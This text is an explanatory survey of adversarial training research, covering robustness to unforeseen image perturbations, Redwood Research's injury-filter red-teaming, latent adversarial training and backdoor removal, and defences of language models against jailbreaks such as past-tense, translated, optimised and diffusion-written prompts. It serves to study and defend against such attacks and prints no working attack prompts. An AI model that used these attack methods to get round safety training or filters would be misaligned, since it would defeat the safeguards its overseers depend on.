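Changing the kind of perturbation does more damage. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks on one type of perturbation and let the attacker choose between that type and another. One of the two types was an L∞ change, which shifted each pixel value by at most 4 levels on a 255-level scale. The other was either an L1 change, with shifts totaling at most 2,000 levels across the image, or a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels.

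| CIFAR-10 network | L∞ attack only | Attacker picks L∞ or L1 | Attacker picks L∞ or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on the worse of the two attacks | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

On MNIST, a network trained on L∞ changes of up to 0.3 classified 91.4% of digits correctly under that attack, but only 0.2% when the attacker could also rotate and shift the digits. A network trained on rotations had 0% accuracy under L∞ attacks.

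Adding the missing type to the training set recovered most of the lost accuracy, as the last row of the table shows. A single network that matched both specialists would score up to 66.2% against the first pair of attacks and 71.0% against the second. The network trained on both types scored about five percentage points lower.

Some of that loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on some tasks, robustness to one kind of change rules out robustness to another. Suppose one input value equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time, and 3,072 further values each average only 0.054 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. The first value alone gives 95% accuracy and withstands any L∞ change smaller than 1, but an L1 change of 2 reverses it. Adding up the other values gives about 99.9% accuracy, and an L1 change of 2 barely moves the total, but an L∞ change of 0.108 reverses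 all of them. They prove that on tasks of this form, every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 50%. Real photographs need not behave like this, but the example shows how training against one change could make a network more vulnerable to another, by moving the network onto features that only the second change can reverse.

Tramèr and Boneh also found something close to the silent ReLU in a real network. Their L∞-trained MNIST network had learned first-layer units of the form ReLU(a(x − ε)), which stay off for a black pixel under any change within the budget. An L2 attack can switch these units on by brightening a few pixels past ε, but the gradient is zero until it does, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Attacks that don't use gradients avoided this problem. Across all the L2 attacks, the network's accuracy was only 11.3%.

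Adding the missing attacks to training didn't solve this problem. A network trained with gradient-based L∞, L1 and L2 attacks learned the same thresholds and appeared robust to all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. An attack type can therefore be part of the stated threat model but effectively missing from the training set if the algorithm generating the examples can't find the damaging ones.

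The combined attacks in the same study test the third kind of absence. For example, the attacker rotates an image by half the permitted angle and adds L∞ noise at half the permitted budget. The networks had trained on each change separately but never on a mixture. Mixing rotation with L∞ noise lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this, because for a linear classifier a mixture of two such noises never does more harm than the more harmful of the two alone. Whether a new combination causes further errors depends on whether the two changes interact in the network's output, as x₁ and x₂ do in the ReLU example.

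### Attacks that nobody trained on

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a broader test with a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The test uses six kinds of attack that the defender isn't supposed to train on: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the image, and patterns resembling fog, snow and textured noise. For each attack, an optimiser searches for the most harmful settings, such as the strength and direction of the snowflakes.

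Their score is the sum of a network's accuracies at six strengths of an attack, divided by the best accuracy achieved by networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as one trained on the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
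| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, moderately large budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on small L∞ changes tripled the score against attacks absent from training. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial training protects only against the perturbations it uses. However, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the L∞ score but lowered the average score against the unforeseen attacks. Somebody who compared the L∞-trained networks only on L∞ attacks would therefore have picked the 16/255 network, despite its weaker resistance to unforeseen attacks.

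L2 adversarial training improved robustness to warping, snow and textured noise, which look nothing like L2 noise, but it gave no substantial gain against fog. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation and added almost no robustness. This suggests that the variety of attacks in training matters more than their number. Methods that use no attacks also helped somewhat. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

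The six attacks are more varied than attacks bounded by the usual norms, but researchers still chose them. At higher strengths their changes are visible, so a low score isn't directly comparable with a failure on invisible perturbations.

### Treating attacks as separate domains

Methods for ordinary distribution shift might help if each attack produces its own distribution of images. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) first tested this premise by training a vision transformer to identify which of nine attacks or attack settings had produced a given CIFAR-10 image. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the attacks do change images in distinguishable ways.

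They then trained classifiers on clean images and several attacks at once, with a penalty for uneven performance:

loss = average over attacks + β × variance over attacks

Suppose one network has losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 on three attacks, and another has 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The first has the lower average, 1.0 against 1.1. With β = 1, the variance adds about 0.51 to the first network's loss and less than 0.01 to the second's, so the second has the lower training loss. The hope is that a network that does equally well on all the training attacks will not do much worse on an attack that somewhat exaggerates the differences between them.

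On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 14.2% to 23.5% when the attacker could try every attack in the main comparison. Against two very different attacks that no network had trained on, it raised accuracy from 4.0% to 31.8% for small warps and from 24.5% to 63.5% for recolouring. Clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.8%. On MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.9%, while clean accuracy fell by nine percentage points.

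The penalty compares less favourably with plain L∞ training. The plain L∞ network scored 16.9% against the full set of CIFAR-10 attacks, but it did worst against an L2 attack that the penalised network had trained on. Against the norm-limited attacks new to every network, the two performed about equally, with 28.9% for plain L∞ training and 27.9% with the penalty. Those attacks were mostly stronger settings or close variants of familiar ones. The clearest evidence for wider protection therefore comes from the warping and recolouring attacks, against which plain L∞ training scored 12.1% and 50.5%. Ibrahim and colleagues say that their results guarantee nothing about attacks they did not test.

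### Masks with new shapes and new colours

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent grids of nested polygons over ImageNet photographs. Six volunteers classified 93.3% of images correctly at the highest opacity used, in a ten-class version of the task. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 26.2%.

The researchers then trained copies of the ResNet-50 for three more epochs on ImageNet, with masks on half the images. For one copy, they used only one mask design, made of triangles in one colour scheme at low opacity. That copy correctly classified 87.2% of the ten-class images when they were masked with a denser grid of hexagons at twice the opacity.

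Robustness also carried over to other shapes. Masks with 5-sided and 20-sided polygons made the ordinary network misclassify 38.7% and 46.8% of the images it had otherwise classified correctly, but the rates were below 16% for all three retrained copies. Rotating the pattern by 45 degrees also made little difference.

Colour was the exception, as the copy that had seen one colour scheme did noticeably worse on others. A second copy, trained on two schemes, did better on both, but all three copies did worse on a scheme that none had seen. The copy trained on randomly chosen masks in two colour schemes did best when the shape, layout and colour were all new.

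The first copy's training masks never varied in polygon shape or colour, yet its robustness extended much more to new shapes than to new colours. Whether a network can handle a new feature therefore depends partly on the features it has already learned. A ResNet-50 may already treat triangles and hexagons of the same colour as similar patterns. However, these masks are fixed designs that nobody optimised against the retrained networks, so an attacker who searched over shapes might still find one that works.

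### A classifier for descriptions of injury

Absence from the training set is harder to define for text, because no norm measures the distance between two sentences with the same meaning. An attacker can completely reword a request to a language model without changing what it asks for. The threat model is then closer to "any text that a person would label the same way", and no training set comes near to covering all such text.

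In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to cover as much of this space as they could for one narrow task. They built a classifier to filter a language model's story continuations. It was meant to reject any in which somebody got hurt, and they hoped to make its failures so rare that they could no longer find any.

Contractors searched for injurious passages that the classifier accepted, and the team added these passages and reworded copies to its training data. Later, a tool showed the contractors which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The contractors could write scenes with combinations of cues that random sampling from ordinary stories would almost never produce. They also knew what an injury was, so they could label new passages correctly, which an L∞ attack cannot do.

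Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find another failure, from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. Performance on ordinary passages didn't suffer. However, contractors could still break the filter, and Redwood later acknowledged that the project had not met its original aim.

The method relies on searchers finding every important kind of failure. The doubled search times don't test this well, because they come from the same kinds of search that produced the training data. Any kind of failure that both the contractors and the tool tend to miss would be absent from both the training data and the test.

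### Perturbing activations

Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the attack could change a network's internal activations and leave the input alone, a method called latent adversarial training. Split the network into an early part f, which turns the input into hidden values, and a late part g, which turns those values into an output. Training then minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

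The silent ReLU shows how adversarial training on hidden units could remove a failure that no training input triggers. The unit h is zero on every training input, but an attacker who can change h directly can shift the score by up to ε times its outgoing weight. Training therefore shrinks that weight, just as L∞ training shrank wₙ in the linear classifier, and this doesn't require knowing that the input (1, 1) triggers the failure. With the same learning rate, budget and error probability as in that example, the weight falls from 10 to zero in about 5,000 steps.

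A trained network has already compressed its inputs into features it uses. Many different texts may lead to similar activations, so one perturbation of the activations could stand in for all of them. Latent adversarial training trains the network on such perturbations. Casper and colleagues tested it by removing backdoors and by using attacks they had left out of training. It usually did better than perturbing the inputs, on both the new attacks and clean data.

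The method assumes that the hidden failure is close to normal activity at the chosen layer and budget, which the defender must pick without knowing what the failure is. In the ReLU example, an attacker who perturbs the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 before the ReLU must raise it by at least 1.3 to have any effect. A large budget, however, may produce activations that no input could cause, and training against these reduces accuracy. As with the siren, the network also learns only to ignore the feature, so if h had been the start of a correct response to a rare situation, training would have removed that response too.

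### Sampling prompts from a generative model

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests, even against elaborate attacks, may still comply when somebody puts the same request in the past tense or another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that existing adversarial training methods search well for the worst change near each training prompt but train on too few kinds of prompt. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model to try to cover more kinds of prompt.

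Most language models write from left to right, so they can continue a prompt but can't easily work backwards from an answer. A diffusion language model fills gaps anywhere in a text. Given a harmful answer, it can fill in prompts that might plausibly have led to it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a harmful answer from an existing collection.
2. Have the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts that fit the answer.
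3. Try each prompt on the model under training and keep the 16 that work best.
4. During training, perturb the numerical form of each prompt's words to make the harmful answer as likely as possible.
5. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway, and penalise changes in its behaviour on ordinary conversations.

The table gives results for Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded. "Optimised text" means a string that an algorithm builds with the model's gradients, and "random variations" means many altered copies of the request. In the fourth column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks worked.

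| Training | Optimised text | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Perturbed word representations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

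Latent adversarial training stopped the random variations completely but hardly affected the diffusion-written prompts. So how well it protects against an unseen failure depends heavily on the failure, at least for the version in this comparison. The two rows above the last show that perturbations and varied prompts each cover something the other misses. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, combining them reduced the share of requests that at least one attack could break to 18%, from 93% with perturbations alone.

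Both the number and the choice of training prompts affected resistance to attacks. In a separate series, increasing the number of diffusion prompts per harmful behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 prompts produced a model that resisted only 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective, at the same rate of compliance with harmless requests.

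The main comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its training data was written with the same diffusion technique as one of the test attacks. That attack was by far the most successful against the other trained models, which hadn't been trained on attacks of this kind. The test requests did come from a different collection than the training data. On the optimised text, the new method did slightly worse than perturbations alone. The main comparison covers five attacks, but not the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the work.

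Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let R be the average worst-case loss over real prompts and R′ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If no loss exceeds M in size, then

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is an upper limit on how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones, averaged over harmful answers. For each answer, the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. With M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two averages could differ by as much as 2, which is large if a typical loss is below 1. Nobody can calculate ε for real language. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't strictly describe the actual training set.

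A model can fail on rare features even when ε is very small. Suppose one way of phrasing requests appears in one in 10,000 real prompts and the diffusion model never produces it. This omission may add as little as 0.0001 to ε, which raises the bound by only 0.002 when M = 10. The trained model could fail on every prompt phrased that way without violating the bound, and an attacker who discovered the phrasing could use it in every attack.

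## How generated adversarial examples differ from natural data

Adversarial training deliberately uses examples that differ from natural data. The generator searches for inputs that the model handles badly, while most inputs the model receives in use are ordinary. This difference affects what the model learns and what its confidence scores mean.

Let p(x) be the probability distribution of the inputs a model will receive in use, and q(x; θ) the distribution of the examples that a generator produces against a model with weights θ. Skew is a systematic difference between q and p. It shifts during training because each update changes θ.

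### Selecting inputs and altering them

A generator can select natural inputs that the model gets wrong, such as photographs taken in fog, or it can alter inputs, as PGD does. If it selects them, then

q(x) = p(x) · s(x) / Z

where s(x) is the chance that the generator keeps input x, and Z is the average of s over all natural inputs.

Importance weighting can correct for selection. It multiplies the loss on each example by p(x)/q(x), so an input that is 20 times too common in the training set gets a twentieth of the weight. The weighted average over q then equals the ordinary average over p:

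Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · L(x) = Σ p(x) · L(x)

If a model gets 5% of natural inputs wrong, and a collector keeps all of those and one in 20 of the rest, errors make up 51% of the collected set. Giving each correctly classified input 20 times the weight of an error brings the errors' share back to 5%. This works only if the set contains some of every kind of input, so it would fail if the collector had kept only errors.

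Importance weighting does not help with altered inputs. If p never produces a photograph with a PGD perturbation, p(x) is zero for that image, and so is its weight. The correction therefore removes the examples that training was meant to add.

Adversarial examples can be possible under the natural data distribution p but very rare. In the Adversarial Spheres experiment, an attack found errors on the data distribution itself, even though the network had made no errors on 20 million random points. Such errors probably account for less than a millionth of the distribution's total probability.

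If the model will face attackers, the weight given to attacked images in training has to come from a judgement about how often attacks will happen and how much harm they would do, not from how often such images occur in natural data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

### Oversampling bad cases on purpose

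Importance weighting also gives a reason to produce skewed data deliberately. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a model cause a disaster with a loss of 10,000, and every other input has a loss of 0.1. The average loss is about 1.1, and most of it comes from disasters. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no disasters. The estimated average loss is then 0.1, but if the sample contains one disaster, the estimate is about 10.

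If half the inputs in a sample cause disasters, and each of those inputs has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate is close to 1.1 every time. In general, the most precise estimates come from sampling each input in proportion to p(x) times the size of its loss. Each training step relies on such an estimate, so more precise estimates make the model's updates less random.

This argument assumes that bad outcomes are more extreme than good ones. But a model might occasionally be able to do about as much good as a disaster does harm, such as by exposing another AI system's plan to cause one. Developers would have the same reason to oversample those cases.

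The argument also assumes that the bad cases can occur in use and that somebody knows roughly how often, because the estimate needs weights that reflect their frequency. Adversarial training usually omits these weights. That may be acceptable when avoiding disasters matters most, but it distorts any output that people read as a probability.

### What a score means when the base rate changes

Suppose a company trains a filter for harmful requests on a set in which half the requests are harmful, although only 1% are harmful in use. The filter gives a new request a score of 0.9. In the training set, nine out of ten requests with that score were harmful, so the odds were 9 to 1. The odds that any request is harmful are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 99 in use, so Bayes' rule gives

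odds in use = 9 × (1/99) / (1/1) = 1/11

This is a probability of about 8%. If 9% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones get this score, then 10,000 requests in use would include 9 harmful and 99 harmless requests with this score. A request needs a score of 0.99 before it is as likely to be harmful as harmless.

The calculation is correct only if the class shares are all that changed. Harmful requests in the training set must resemble those in use, and so must harmless ones. Picking extra harmful requests at random meets this condition, but adversarial selection does not, because it picks the requests in each class that the current filter misclassifies.

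For example, suppose the current filter relies heavily on whether a request mentions a weapon. An adversarial search will then collect harmful requests that don't mention one and harmless requests that do. The figures below are invented.

| | Harmful requests that mention a weapon | Harmless requests that mention a weapon | Chance that a request mentioning a weapon is harmful, if 1% of all requests are |
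|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| In the selected set | 20% | 60% | 0.3% |

A new filter that used only this feature would learn from the selected set that mentioning a weapon is a sign of a harmless request. Correcting for the base rate would give an estimate of 0.3%, when the true figure is 15%. Full importance weights would fix the error, but calculating them requires the probability that each request was selected, which is rarely known for an adversarial search.

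### Perturbations that give away the label

Altered examples can also contain clues to the correct label that natural data lack. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute its perturbation. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier, the attack subtracts the same pattern from every cat and adds it to every dog. A more flexible network could learn to detect the pattern and infer the label from its sign.

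Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this effect in a network trained on ImageNet and named it label leaking. They trained and tested one network on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, and another on examples made with a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The second method doesn't require the correct label.

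| Attack used in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Robustness can't explain this, because a perfectly robust network would do equally well on both.

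Kurakin and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues for label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an attacked digit correctly only when the attack had used the correct label. They found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, too few to stand out among the network's other errors.

They suggest that a single step is such a simple transformation that a network can learn to recognise it. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or didn't use the correct label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also reports that the effect doesn't occur in training with PGD.

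*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its experiments showed label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct label. It proposes instead that training on single-step examples reshapes the loss so that a full step in the attack's direction lowers the loss rather than raising it. Under either explanation, the network has adapted to a predictable generator, so testing it with the same generator will overstate its robustness.

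### AdvProp and the two-distribution hypothesis

Adversarial training can also make a network worse on natural images. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Tan and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, on ImageNet. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 81.7% with ordinary training and 78.2% when it trained only on PGD examples with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

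"Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition" hypothesizes that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so what a network learns from one transfers poorly to the other. As a first test, the researchers trained networks on adversarial images and then finished the training on clean ones. This raised EfficientNet-B3's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points over adversarial training alone, to just below the result of ordinary training. The much larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

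Their main method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image at once but treats them differently in batch normalisation. This is a common network layer that rescales each hidden value h:

output = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ are statistics of the current batch of images. The scale γ and offset β are parameters that the network learns. If a batch mixes two distributions, μ and σ may describe neither of them well. AdvProp therefore has two sets of normalisation layers and shares all its other weights. Each training step goes as follows:

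1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the adversarial set of normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the clean set and on the attacked images with the adversarial set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, only the clean set is used. The table compares clean accuracy on ImageNet for three training methods. "Shared normalisation" means training on clean and attacked images together with one set of normalisation layers.

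| Network | Ordinary training | Shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

AdvProp improved every network tested, and the gains were generally larger for bigger networks. An even larger EfficientNet trained with AdvProp reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for networks trained on ImageNet alone. Gains were also larger on harder images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%.

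In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reproduced the improvement on ResNet-50, from 76.2% to 77.0%. Attacking only a fifth of the images, with no clean copies of them in the batch, still gave 76.6%. When the researchers sped the method up further by computing attacks with the current batch's statistics, label leaking returned. Those statistics depend on every image in the batch, so information can pass from one image to another. Shuffling the images during normalisation solved the problem.

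In the last row of the AdvProp table, EfficientNet-B7 did almost as well without separate normalisation, which fits the hypothesis poorly. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can handle both distributions without it, and that their small perturbation budget kept the distributions close.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

Giving clean and adversarial images their own normalisation layers separates both the statistics (μ and σ) and the learned parameters (γ and β). The hypothesis concerns the statistics, and *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) supported it by showing that these differed clearly between clean and adversarial images.

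Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated the effect of batch statistics from that of normalisation parameters in a ResNet-50. When clean and attacked images shared statistics but had separate parameters, the network was about as accurate on both as with two full sets of normalisation layers. They also tried kinds of normalisation that don't use batch statistics, which should have removed any problem with mixed statistics. The networks still lost almost all their robustness unless they had separate parameters.

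Very few separate parameters for adversarial images can be enough to improve a network's accuracy on clean ones. A vision transformer combines information from an image using a list of learned numbers called a classification token. Rebuffi and colleagues gave one such network a second token for adversarial images, which added 768 parameters to 86 million. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose to 83.56%, about 0.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

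Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 88.06% | 7.03% |
| Everything separate, adversarial set in use | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| Everything separate, clean set in use | 94.91% | 0.10% |
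| Only parameters separate, adversarial set in use | 81.86% | 44.63% |
| Only statistics separate, adversarial set in use | 85.49% | 42.96% |

At this budget, separating either the statistics or the parameters restored most of the robustness. At 16/255, separating the parameters still matched the full method, with robustness of about 23%, while separating the statistics gave only 10.64%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the earlier comparison was flawed because it passed clean and adversarial images through layers with different parameters, which themselves change the statistics. When both used the same parameters, the difference in statistics nearly disappeared. In an ordinary network, adversarial perturbations shifted the statistics no more than random noise of the same size did, although the noise did far less harm.

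Means and standard deviations are crude summaries, so clean and adversarial images could still differ in ways these tests miss. But the tests undermine the claim that mixed statistics cause the damage. Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the network is learning two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and needs a few separate parameters for each. To support this, they gave a network with fully shared normalisation two output layers, one for each kind of image. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was 16.50%, compared with 0.48% when everything was shared.

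In *Easy Batch Normalization*, Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov (2022) perturbed images to make them easier to classify and gave these images their own normalisation layers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than with AdvProp (93.81% against 93.62% for the smaller of two networks). The differences are tiny, but they suggest that AdvProp's benefit may not depend on the extra images being adversarial.

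AdvProp also doesn't make a single classifier accurate on both clean and adversarial images. In the CIFAR-10 table, switching to the robust set of layers raises the network's robustness from almost zero to 46%, but lowers its clean accuracy from about 95% to 83%.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

One explanation of this cost is that the two goals conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that they can. Their example has the same form as the one Tramèr and Boneh later used, with a first value that matches the label 95% of the time and many faint values that an L∞ attacker can reverse. The proof rests on a comparison of two inputs:

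1. An attacked input from class +1 usually has a first value that points to +1 and faint values that point to −1.
2. A clean input from class −1 looks the same if its first value happens to be wrong.
3. The classifier can't tell these inputs apart, so whenever it is right about one, it is wrong about the other.
4. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs, and the second only 5% of clean ones. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

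A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data does not raise these limits.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced the TRADES method. They split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

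Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any change in the output under attack. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

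These results show that the method can trade one kind of accuracy for the other, but they don't show why the trade-off is necessary. A network trained on too little data might behave the same way.

Another problem with their theoretical example is that it places inputs on a line whose correct label switches every ε, so moving an input by ε can change its correct label. An input changed in this way isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. Tsipras and colleagues' example has a milder version of this problem, because after the attack even an ideal classifier would usually judge the other class more likely.

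### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, point out that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks can reach 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images. Adversarial training must therefore lower accuracy on clean images by making the networks generalise less well to new ones.

Robust training can reduce accuracy when there are few training examples. In one problem, the correct answer is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and an attacker can shift them slightly. With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which also gives the right answer at whole numbers outside the training set. Robust training has to make the curve flat around every training point, and the resulting staircase is often wrong between those points. With 25,000 examples, robust training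 does better than ordinary training. The two goals don't conflict in this problem, because the true staircase is both accurate and robust.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how even a correctly labelled extra example can harm a model. Suppose a model receives two input values, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer always equals x₁. The model has to learn a weight for each input, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. Its original data contain no information about either weight, and it picks the smallest weights that fit the data.

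1. Before the extra example, the model picks 0 and 0. It is wrong only about x₁.
2. The extra example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, with the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5.
3. The model is now half as wrong about x₁ but has started to use x₂.
4. If natural inputs have an average square of 1 along x₁ and 10 along x₂, and the two values are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

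The extra example does harm because it gives both values equal importance, while natural inputs vary much more in x₂. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that such examples do no harm if natural inputs vary equally in all directions, or if there are enough examples to determine every weight.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because there is too little data, the drop should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 in their 2019 experiments. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had reported that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such drop on MNIST and attribute the difference to the random initial weights.

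Robust self-training provides another test, using unlabelled images. An ordinary network labels the extra images, and a new network then trains adversarially on them and the original data. The CIFAR-10 results below use 500,000 extra images and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
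| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images improved both clean and robust accuracy, which we wouldn't expect if the two goals strictly conflicted. But ordinary training also benefited from them. When both methods used the extra images, adversarial training's clean accuracy was still 4.6 percentage points lower than ordinary training's, compared with 7.9 points lower without them.

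More recent networks have narrowed the gap further. The best vision transformer of Huang and colleagues roughly matched the clean accuracy of the ordinary network in this table and stayed robust on most test images. It was trained on far more data and had a different design, so the comparison favors it. Researchers still treat the trade-off as a problem to solve, as in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

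Too little data therefore seems to explain much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but probably not all of it. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features. The next-class experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this, since a network learned to classify real photographs from such features alone. Adversarial training stops networks from relying on those features, and they may need far more data to find robust ones that work as well. If some of the allowed perturbations change what people see, part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness would remain even with unlimited data.

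## Which features and classes adversarial training favours

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small perturbations, but it also changes which features the network uses and lowers accuracy far more on some classes than on others. The threat model determines how easily an attacker can reverse each feature. Training then shifts weight to features that are hard to reverse, whether or not they are the right ones.

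A spurious feature, such as a water background in images of waterbirds, correlates with the label in the training data but not in every setting where people use the model. A core feature, such as the bird's shape, indicates the label in every setting. Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, although one might expect the opposite from Gilmer and Hendrycks's view that adversarial examples are one case of models relying on superficial patterns.

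### The price of a feature

Suppose a linear classifier receives a core value x₁ and a spurious value x₂, both of which equal the label (+1 or −1) throughout training. It can use x₁ alone or give each value a weight of 0.5. Both choices give the same score on natural data but different protection against an attacker with budget ε.

| Norm of the attack | What multiplies ε | Largest shift, x₁ only | Largest shift, half weight on each |
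|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The largest weight | ε | 0.5ε |
| L2 | The L2 length of the weights | ε | 0.71ε |
| L∞ | The sum of the weights' sizes | ε | ε |

Under an L1 or L2 budget, using both features forces the attacker to divide the budget between them. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can change both values by the full ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help. Putting all the weight on x₂ does help if x₂ is on a larger scale. If it equals +3 or −3, a weight of 1/3 on x₂ alone gives the same score, and the largest shift an L∞ attacker can cause in that score falls to ε/3.

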